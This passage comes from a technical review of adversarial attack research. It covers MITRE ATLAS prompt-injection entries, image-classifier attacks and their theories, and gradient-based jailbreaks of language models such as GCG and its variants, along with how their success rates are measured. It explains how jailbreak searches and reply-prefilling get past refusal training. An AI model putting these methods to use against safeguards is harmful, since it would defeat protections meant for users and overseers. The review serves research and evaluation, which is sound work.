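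Even the entries about fooling a model may not describe new tricks. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS, sorts prompt injections into six classes based only on how the attacker constructs the injected text. For example, an attacker might disguise the source of an instruction or give the model a reason to comply with it. The classification ignores where the text is hidden, so it treats poisoned memories and poisoned tools as new channels for familiar constructions. By this classification, AI Agent Context Poisoning and its two variants would add three entries to ATLAS but no new way of subverting a model.

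Damianakis and Psounis also merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. Most attacks combined several techniques drawn from only a few of the six classes. They present the claim that six classes are enough as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute, and these results don't prove it. The results do show how much the count depends on what whoever compiles it wants to know. A company that runs an agent needs to know that somebody can tamper with the agent's memory, even if the attack text is of a familiar type.

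Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes "subversion mechanisms", but they derived them from how developers train and prompt language models and how the models respond to human-like framing, without measuring anything inside a model. ATLAS is even less useful for judging whether researchers design attacks from knowledge of a model's internals, because it records what attackers do and not how they came up with it. A jailbreak found by trial and error and one based on the refusal direction could fall under the same entry.

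### Maturity labels

Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques a maturity label, which states the level of evidence behind them:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Damianakis and Psounis mention an exploit that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, without the victim having to click on anything. Microsoft confirmed that it worked. Under MITRE's definitions, a working exploit like this qualifies as "demonstrated", but "realized" requires an actual attack.

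The labels could separate growth in research from growth in real attacks, which the combined count can't do. A rise in "realized" techniques would mean that attackers were using a wider range of methods. But the notes that introduced the labels give only overall totals, not the number of the 66 techniques at each level. MITRE also only began labelling in September 2025, so no earlier series exists for comparison.

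The labels don't indicate how often attackers use a technique either, because one incident is enough for "realized" and further incidents don't change the label. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google measurement that malicious prompt injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. ATLAS already listed prompt injection, so such an increase doesn't change its count of techniques.

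### Comparison with ATT&CK

ATT&CK shows how a catalogue with the same structure grows once it is well established. The totals below are for its main part, which covers enterprise networks, and come from MITRE's *Updates* for April 2023, October 2024, April 2026 and October 2026.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 196 | 411 | 607 |
| October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 |
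| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

The combined count grew by about 4.4% a year, which would double it in roughly 16 years. Even before its jump, ATLAS was growing at more than four times that percentage, but only because it was so small. It was gaining about 12 entries a year, while ATT&CK gained about 28. Since September 2025, ATLAS has also gained entries faster than ATT&CK. It gained about 30 in the six months to May 2026, and ATT&CK gained 9 in the six months to October.

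The difference suggests that ATLAS's editors are temporarily filling gaps in the catalogue as they cover a new kind of target. The slowdown after November 2025 fits this explanation, though six months is too short to be sure. New agent products could also lead to further additions for years.

ATT&CK has also had editorial changes that look like growth. In April 2026 MITRE split the enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15 although intruders had not acquired a new goal. In October it restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared several versions earlier. The restored technique would appear as an addition in a count of mobile techniques.

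### The OWASP and NIST lists

Neither of the other two well-known lists shows a similar jump, and their formats would make one hard to see. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. The list always has ten entries, so OWASP can add a new risk only by removing an old one or merging two. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. OWASP has covered agents in a separate list, so its coverage has grown through more lists rather than longer ones.

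The current edition of the NIST taxonomy predates ATLAS's autumn 2025 additions, so it could not have included them. The three lists also categorize attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that they share little beyond the distinction between prompt injections typed by a user and those contained in outside material. Combining the lists into a single count would therefore require redefining "technique".

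## Attacks on image classifiers and the theories behind them

Unlike ATLAS entries, research papers usually explain how someone arrived at an attack. The papers on image classifiers go back to 2013, and the earliest method was a mathematical search rather than trial and error. The next came from a theory about why networks are vulnerable. Later attacks became stronger mainly because researchers got better at optimisation. Researchers also proposed more theories about why networks are vulnerable, but didn't settle the question.

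### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether a network that recognises a picture also recognises pictures almost identical to it. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised

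c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network favours l, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. A standard gradient-based algorithm did the minimising, and they repeated it with different values of c to find the smallest change that worked. The method succeeded on every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled each altered picture an ostrich.

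Trial and error would have found few such attacks. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes calculated to fool the network reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The same images often fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of a set of 60,000 training images. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, images made for a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other half 22% to 50% of the time. Noise of the same size fooled them less than 3% of the time.

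The attack in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used gradients but didn't rely on a theory of why it worked, and the paper offered no settled explanation. It calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change to its input. The limits for the eight layers multiply to roughly 800,000, so large amplification is possible, but this doesn't show that it happens. The paper acknowledged that the calculation couldn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. It also suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, individually improbable but always close by, though it said "a deep understanding" of how often they appear was lacking.

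### The linearity hypothesis and the fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even the simplest model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. Take a linear model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so

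change in score = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, although a typical input on its own shifts it by only 0.001. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. This explains why noise does so little harm, and why the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

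Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that common designs come close, because their designers make them that way so that they are easy to train. Near a given image, the gradient of the loss J then plays the part of the weights, and the best change is

ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient and no search. With changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, it fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of handwritten digits and a deeper network on 89.4%.

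The theory also led to testable predictions. If networks are nearly linear, adversarial examples should fill broad regions in the right direction rather than isolated pockets. When the researchers gradually increased the change along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong answers persisted over long, unbroken stretches. Adversarial examples should also transfer between networks, because different networks learn similar weights. On images that fooled both the deep network and a linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose response weakens with distance from the examples it has learned, agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. These results give the theory some support, though 54.3% is still far above chance for a model meant as the non-linear contrast.

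*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" and offered a rival to it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption of the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the assumption is that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the fast gradient sign direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did.

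The assumption is therefore false as stated, but it may still be a good approximation, because a function can cross many pieces and still be nearly straight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had measured this on 2,000 test images and found that the network's raw score for the wrong class rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

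The fast gradient sign method came from a claim about how networks behave, so it is partly guided by mechanism. The theory made the method fast. As Carlini and Wagner point out, the method was never meant to find the smallest change, and slower searches find smaller ones. Speed mattered more to defenders, because it made adversarial training practical. In this training, developers add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. It reduced the deep network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

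### Stronger attacks through better optimisation

If networks were exactly linear, one step would be enough, because the gradient would be the same everywhere. In practice an attacker does better by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each, so the next improvement came from correcting for the ways in which networks are not linear. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made popular. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule as

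xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ))

where α is the size of a step and Π moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step has taken it too far. The search usually starts from several random points, in case one of them leads to a dead end.

Madry and colleagues found that searches from many random points reached similarly high losses. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they argued from this that PGD is the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. The argument is about how well the search works, so it would hold whatever made the network vulnerable.

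Carlini and Wagner improved the search by comparing alternatives. They tested seven formulas for "the network gives the wrong answer", each combined with three ways of keeping pixel values valid, on 1,000 random cases. The best formula was about three times as good as the worst, cross-entropy, which was the loss that earlier work had most often recommended. This work meets all three conditions for systematic research.

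They also worked out why some formulas did badly. A network's final step, called softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities. The probability of the wrong class barely moves near the original image and rises sharply near the adversarial one, so no fixed balance between keeping the change small and changing the answer works in both regions. The better formulas used the raw scores, which change steadily. They measured this behavior in the model, but presented it as an explanation of results they already had. The attack came from comparing the formulas.

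The new attacks defeated defensive distillation, in which developers train a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. Its inventors hoped this would smooth out the blind spots thought to contain adversarial examples. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new ones succeeded every time. A month earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had explained why the defense seemed to work. Distillation makes the raw scores very large, so the probabilities stay near 0 or 1 and ordinary attacks have no usable gradient. After they scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes, a standard attack worked on 96.4% of images.

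### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Distillation was an early example of a common problem, in which a defence hides the gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this "obfuscated gradients". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly.

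| What hides the gradient | Example of a defence | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient | compressing the image before classifying it | uses a smooth stand-in for that step when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | resizing and padding the image at random | averages the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of computation | using a generative model to "clean" the image | replaces the chain with a stand-in, or searches only among images it would leave alone |

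The designers of the random-resizing defence dismissed an attack on all its possible variations as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that averaged the gradient reduced the accuracy to zero.

Another of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, came directly from the linearity hypothesis. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer, so that the network can no longer respond linearly to small changes. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack, or 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy close to 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the defence weaker.

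The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The claims made for them held up but were modest. The stronger defence, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

A researcher should suspect a hidden gradient when a one-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. These results should not happen when the gradient is informative, because the attack that does worse has more steps or more information to use.

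As a remedy, Athalye and colleagues recommend testing each defence with an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. The attack must obey only the limits that the defence claims to assume, such as the maximum change to a pixel. If a defence has withstood only existing attacks, the tests show only that those attacks fail.

These attacks fit the definition of mechanism-guided better than the fast gradient sign method does. The attackers made their diagnosis before the attack and tested it by supplying a usable gradient while leaving the defence in place. Their attacks did far better than ones that ignored the diagnosis. But they understood how the defences worked and didn't need to know why networks have adversarial examples at all.

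In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) reported that he and three colleagues had broken thirteen more defences in two months. Evaluation had improved in one respect, since ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, but those attacks were too weak. Many of the defences again worked by making the gradient hard to follow, although their designers had argued at length that this did not explain their results.

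Carlini gives three causes. Good evaluation is difficult. Each main conference was receiving fifty to a hundred submissions on defences, too many for the few qualified reviewers. Researchers who break their own defence also have nothing to publish. He adds that reviewers tend to reject defences that claim to work only under limited conditions, which rewards exaggeration. He found no "new deep lesson" in any of the thirteen, which matters for a count of attacks. Breaking defences had become routine enough that *AutoAdvExBench* later made it a test for language models.

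### Predictive but fragile features

While some researchers were breaking defences, others were still trying to explain why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the correct label. On this view, a network trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore these patterns, so it isn't making a mistake when it responds to tiny changes in them.

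They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero over all images. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

A feature is robust if its average correlation with the label stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but loses this correlation under attack.

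To test the idea, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, would still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
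|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The bottom row is the most convincing because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call dogs cats in the test and score below chance. The score of 43.7% means that the invisible changes carried information about the classes.

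The account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered images.

Fragile features can't account for every adversarial example, though. Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are enough to cause adversarial examples.

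### Superposition

The theory of fragile features is about data. Superposition is a claim about the inside of the network: it represents more features than it has neurons, so several features have to share the same neurons. Each feature i corresponds to a direction vᵢ in the activations, and the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

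aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. The sum is interference. On ordinary images most features are absent, so the interference is small. An attacker can switch on many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the reading for the target goes up by 1. As in the linear model, many small contributions add up.

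Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they compared, the robust network had about half the average interference of the other.

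Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows how to control superposition in a real network, so they could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate activations into individual features, could reconstruct each network's activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis concede that they can't tell how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

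*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the most effective change to an input from the arrangement of the network's features. In small linear networks, the changes found by PGD closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows nearly the same gradient whether or not the features overlap.

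Their other results are stronger evidence. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing needed to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks also transferred more often between networks whose features were arranged similarly. The team varied the arrangements by changing correlations in the training data, and the transfer rate rose from 5% for unrelated arrangements to 98% for nearly identical ones.

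On real images, the effect depends on how tightly the network has to compress the classes. When ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, interference predicted how an attack would affect the classes not directly involved, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16, so interference accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They also argue that superposition is the norm in widely used networks, since many have more classes than dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper, cautions that counting dimensions alone can't establish that a network computes in superposition.

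In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects the theory with fragile, or non-robust, features. He used the same toy network, but made 70 of the 100 features weak to represent non-robust features and the other 30 strong to represent robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. At two of those levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100. Adversarial training thus seems to reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to represent.

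The clean result is partly due to the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and the attack's strength was 10% of the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attacker could change the input by more than four times the size of a weak feature at its strongest. That was enough to erase or invent any weak feature, so the network gained little by keeping them. Real features don't divide so neatly into two groups, and Elimadi names tests on real networks as the next step.

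### Whether any theory has produced a stronger attack

The best candidate is DeepFool, which Carlini and Wagner describe among the forerunners of their own method. It treats the network as if it were linear, calculates the shortest route across the boundary to another class, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. It finds smaller changes than the method of Szegedy and colleagues did. It is unclear how much the linearity hypothesis contributed to DeepFool, because replacing a curved function with a straight one and then correcting the error is a standard numerical technique, useful even for functions that nobody believes to be linear.

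Neither the theory of fragile features nor that of superposition led to a stronger attack in any of these studies. Ilyas and colleagues used gradient attacks to find the fragile features. Stevinson and colleagues say their work "introduces no novel attacks". Earlier research on superposition derived an attack from the arrangement of features in toy networks, but Gorton and Lewis used an ordinary gradient attack for their main results because they considered it more powerful.

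A theory that correctly predicts the gradient doesn't help an attacker who can already compute it. It could be more useful to an attacker who can't see the target's weights and has to rely on transfer. If transfer depends on shared arrangements of features, that attacker could look for an open model that resembles the target. The range from 5% to 98% suggests that the choice of model could matter a great deal, but those figures come from toy networks, and Stevinson and colleagues didn't try to select a model this way.

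## Gradient search against language models

Attacks on image classifiers became stronger mainly through better optimisation. Since 2023 the same has been true of a family of attacks on language models that grew out of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and now has more than 30 members. Researchers have largely automated the search for jailbreaks on models whose weights are public, but they have had less success in measuring the results. Published success rates for GCG on one model, Llama-2-7B, range from 23.7% to 88%.

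### Why text is harder to attack than images

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. An attacker usually can't change those numbers slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, because the result would match no token. They have to replace one token with another, and a gradient is an unreliable guide to such large changes because it describes the effect of small ones.

The alternative is to try tokens one by one, but there are too many. If an attacker adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible combinations. Even changing one token at a time leaves 300,000 options at each step, and testing each option requires running the model.

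A paper co-written by Nicholas Carlini reported that automatic search failed to produce reliable attacks on aligned language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which he later co-wrote with Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), introduced GCG as a way around this problem.

### How GCG searches

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like nonsense. It then changes the suffix to make one particular opening to the reply more likely, an opening in which the model agrees to help. If the tokens of that opening are t₁ to t_H, the loss is

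L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request and suffix)

The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the opening a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when the probability is 90%. The opening mentions the subject of the request. If it were only a general word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would agree to something harmless.

To choose a replacement, GCG computes a gradient for each position in the suffix, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. If g is that gradient, the estimated fall in the loss from replacing token a with token b is

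estimated fall = g_a − g_b

Replacing a token is a jump rather than a small step, so the estimate is rough, and GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. It picks candidates from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix. The method is greedy because it always keeps the best candidate at each step, even if another would have led to a lower loss later.

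An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used nearly the same procedure, but it picked one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG compares candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and got these results on Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Model produces an exact harmful string | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | The same suffix, on 100 new requests |
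|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The suffixes also transferred to commercial models of the time. Zou and colleagues built several suffixes on small open models, tried them in turn, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude 2. The best single suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

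### No account of refusal

GCG's loss has no term for refusal, so the same procedure can push a model towards any text, as the exact strings in the first column show. The fast gradient sign method started from a claim about how networks respond to their inputs. GCG's only comparable assumption is that a model which has begun to agree will continue agreeing. Zou and colleagues took this assumption from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its internals.

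Researchers still don't know why the assumption works as well as it does. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, weigh two explanations. Either the suffix produces the opening, which then produces the harmful answer, or the likelihood of the opening merely tracks the model's general willingness to comply. Attacks sometimes succeed even though the model never gives the intended opening, which supports the second explanation. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis couldn't rule out either and suspect both are partly right.

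Their figures show that the loss can be only loosely connected to the outcome. On Llama-3.1-8B, one attack reached a loss of 1.45 and succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, while another reached 0.55 and succeeded on 71. On Gemma-7B, two attacks also reached about 0.55 but succeeded less than half as often. Gemma often began its response by agreeing but then refused.

An attacker who has the weights can skip the search and write the opening of the model's reply themselves. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple versions of this. For 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, at least one version worked, while their own GCG attack did hardly better than no attack on that model. The whole experiment took about 7 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 64 for GCG. For attacks on open models, the search may be an indirect way to get an opening that the attacker can simply type.

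*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) changed the goal of the search from the opening that GCG targets to an objective based on the model's internal representations. This raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 41% to 69%.

### Three ways of searching

Most later methods keep GCG's coordinate search, which changes one or a few tokens at a time, and modify other parts of the attack. I-GCG varies the wording of the target, replaces several tokens in one step, and starts the search on hard requests from suffixes that worked on easy ones. *AttnGCG* (2024) adds a loss term based on how the model distributes its attention over the prompt. *SlotGCG* (2026) searches for the best places to insert tokens instead of putting them all at the end.

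Continuous relaxation avoids the jumps at first. The search treats each position as a blend of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, so the gradient can adjust the proportions smoothly. Each blend must eventually become a real token, and much of the progress can be lost when it does. GBDA and PEZ, which both failed in the table above, work this way. COLD, a later method of the same type, did better. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, compared 17 jailbreaks and measured a success rate of 45% for COLD on Llama-2-7B, against 56% for GCG.

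Gradient-free methods change tokens at random and keep the changes that help. In the same comparison, the most successful attack on Llama-2-7B, at 88%, was LAA, which combines random search with a human-written template. *PAL* (2024) tests the contribution of gradients more cleanly. It describes GCG++, an improved version of GCG, and a variant of GCG++ that uses no gradients. The variant beat the original GCG and came close to the full GCG++, so gradients may matter less to this family of attacks than its name implies.

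According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), GCG has two faults when it builds one suffix for many requests. It minimises the average loss, so it keeps working on requests that already succeed, and it follows a single search path, which may not lead to a good suffix. The paper's method, BOSS, runs several short searches, continues the most promising, and chooses among the results partly by their loss on the hardest requests. It takes the same total number of steps as one long search.

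BOSS raised the success rate of GCG on Llama-2-7B from 43.7% to 78.7%. When Xiao and colleagues used the new criteria only to decide which searches to continue, the rate was 55.0%, and when they used them only for the final choice, it was 65.2%. When they tried the suffixes on Gemma-7B, success rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%.

### Whether the improvements add up

If the family is cumulative, a good idea should also help methods other than the one its inventors started from. Two of the 2026 papers tested this on Llama-2-7B:

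| Starting method | Without SlotGCG | With SlotGCG | Without BOSS | With BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 52% | 80% | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 62% | 90% | 29.8% | 66.8% |
| AttnGCG | 42% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| GJO | not tested | not tested | 64.3% | 82.7% |
| GBDA | 6% | 44% | not tested | not tested |

Both additions helped every method in the table, which is good evidence that they improve something general. The starting methods are harder to rank. I-GCG is meant to improve on GCG, but it is 10 points ahead in one set of tests and 14 behind in the other. AttnGCG beat GCG by 11 points in its own paper, according to one of the two judges used there, but is 10 points behind here. Although each result may be correct for its own setup, a researcher who wants to build on the best existing method still can't tell which one that is.

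Authors can also credit a gain to the wrong cause. In GCG++, rewording the target to fit the way Llama-2 formats its replies was enough to raise the success rate from 56% to 76%, and all the changes together reached 80%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found the same problem in their own work. Placing an optimised suffix in the model's side of the conversation beat the best-known placement by a wide margin on Llama-3.1-8B. With the same target wording for both placements, the advantage nearly vanished on two of the three models.

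The table has no result for SlotGCG and BOSS combined. They change different parts of the attack, so using both might help more than using either alone, but the rates are already so close to 100% that the combined gain would have to be smaller than the two separate gains added together.

### How one method gets rates from 88% to 23.7%

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Most of this spread must come from differences between the experiments, because when Xiao and colleagues ran GCG three times on this model, the results had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis instead think chance is the likely reason, since GCG picks its candidates at random.

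Half of it already appears in the original paper, which gives 88% for one shared suffix and 56% for separate suffixes. The 88% is also based on only 25 requests (22 of 25), so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 70% to 96%.

Measured success rates also depend on how replies are judged. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the rule in GCG's code, which counts any reply as a success, even an off-topic one, unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. *AttnGCG* scored GCG both with such a rule and with a GPT model as judge. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 51% with the rule and 46% with the GPT model, but on Llama-3-8B the rates were 67% and 35%. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the measured success of I-GCG against one Qwen model ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which language model judged the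 replies. The judge also guided the search in those tests, so the attacks differed as well as the scores.

GCG's score also depends on the mix of requests used to test it. Llama-2-7B answered 31% of Chu and colleagues' questions without any jailbreak, so GCG's 56% was a gain of 25 points. The questions covered 16 categories of forbidden content, and without a jailbreak the eight models tested answered 86% of those on political activities and 8% of those on terrorism.

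Budgets are hard to compare because a "step" means different things in different attacks. In GCG it is a round of optimisation in which the model evaluates many candidates, while in TAP, which uses a second language model to rewrite requests, it is a single query. Even two papers that run the same number of GCG steps can have different budgets. Xiao and colleagues tested a quarter as many candidates per step as Zou and colleagues, which may help explain why their shared suffix scored 43.7% rather than 84%.

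Finally, many researchers write their own version of GCG or adapt somebody else's, and small errors can have large effects. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated a published test of GCG against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The published success rates were 4% on one model and 15% on another, but the repeat gave 42% and 88%. The original code optimised the attack with one prompt template and tested it with a different one, and StruQ's apparent protection came largely from this mismatch.

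The published rates on Llama-2-7B differ in several of these respects at once, so the figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Attempts at fairer comparison in 2026

In a review that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Xu and colleagues measured stability, transfer and token use as well as the usual success rate. The ranking of the 13 attacks they tested depended on the measure. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a harmless-looking task, had the highest average success rate over ten models, 66.6%, but the worst stability. LAA ranked third on success and first on stability and transfer, but used the most tokens.

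The stability ranking does not distinguish attacks that always work from attacks that always fail. Xu and colleagues repeated each attack ten times per question and took the standard deviation of the outcomes. For an attack that succeeds with probability p, that is about √(p(1 − p)), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1. ReNeLLM ranks last because its results often varied between tries on the same question, while an attack that never worked would have ranked first.

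Cost can also go directly into the success rate. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each successful attack a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of extra steps it took and N the maximum allowed. They compared GCG with two attacks in ordinary language: PAIR, which rewrites a request repeatedly, and PAP, which rewrites it once. GCG lost 7.0 to 8.7 points on three small open models but kept its rank on all of them. PAIR fell just below PAP on two of the three.

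Both outcomes depend on the details of the formula. With a penalty three times as large, GCG would have tied with PAP on Mistral-7B. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the largest possible penalty, because Menon and Cheng let it use all its steps even after a success. It is also doubtful whether the penalty should apply to GCG. Menon and Cheng justify it by the chance that a company notices repeated queries, but an attacker usually runs GCG on a private copy of an open model, where no company is watching.

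*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on how to judge whether an attack succeeded. Across seven jailbreak papers, it found seven different combinations of criterion and method for doing this. Its own method uses language models to split a reply into pieces, keep only those that answer the harmful request, and judge what is left. An attack counts as a success only if the answer is complete and on topic. The method's verdicts matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult replies.

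This kind of judge should give lower scores to attacks whose replies avoid refusal phrases without giving a real answer. GCG's original rule counted such replies as full successes. The judge's high agreement with human labels is partly due to both using the same criterion. Someone who considers a partial answer harmful would label the replies differently. A better judge also doesn't correct for unequal budgets.

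*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks, giving each the same budget of calls to the target model. The winner often depended on the size of that budget. On Llama-3.1-8B with five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and BoN, which makes small random changes to the text, on 43.5%. With 100 calls, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, averaged a 90.7% success rate across five models and beat every automated method except ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM needed only about four calls to the target, but it made many more to the model that does its rewriting, which don't count towards the budget.

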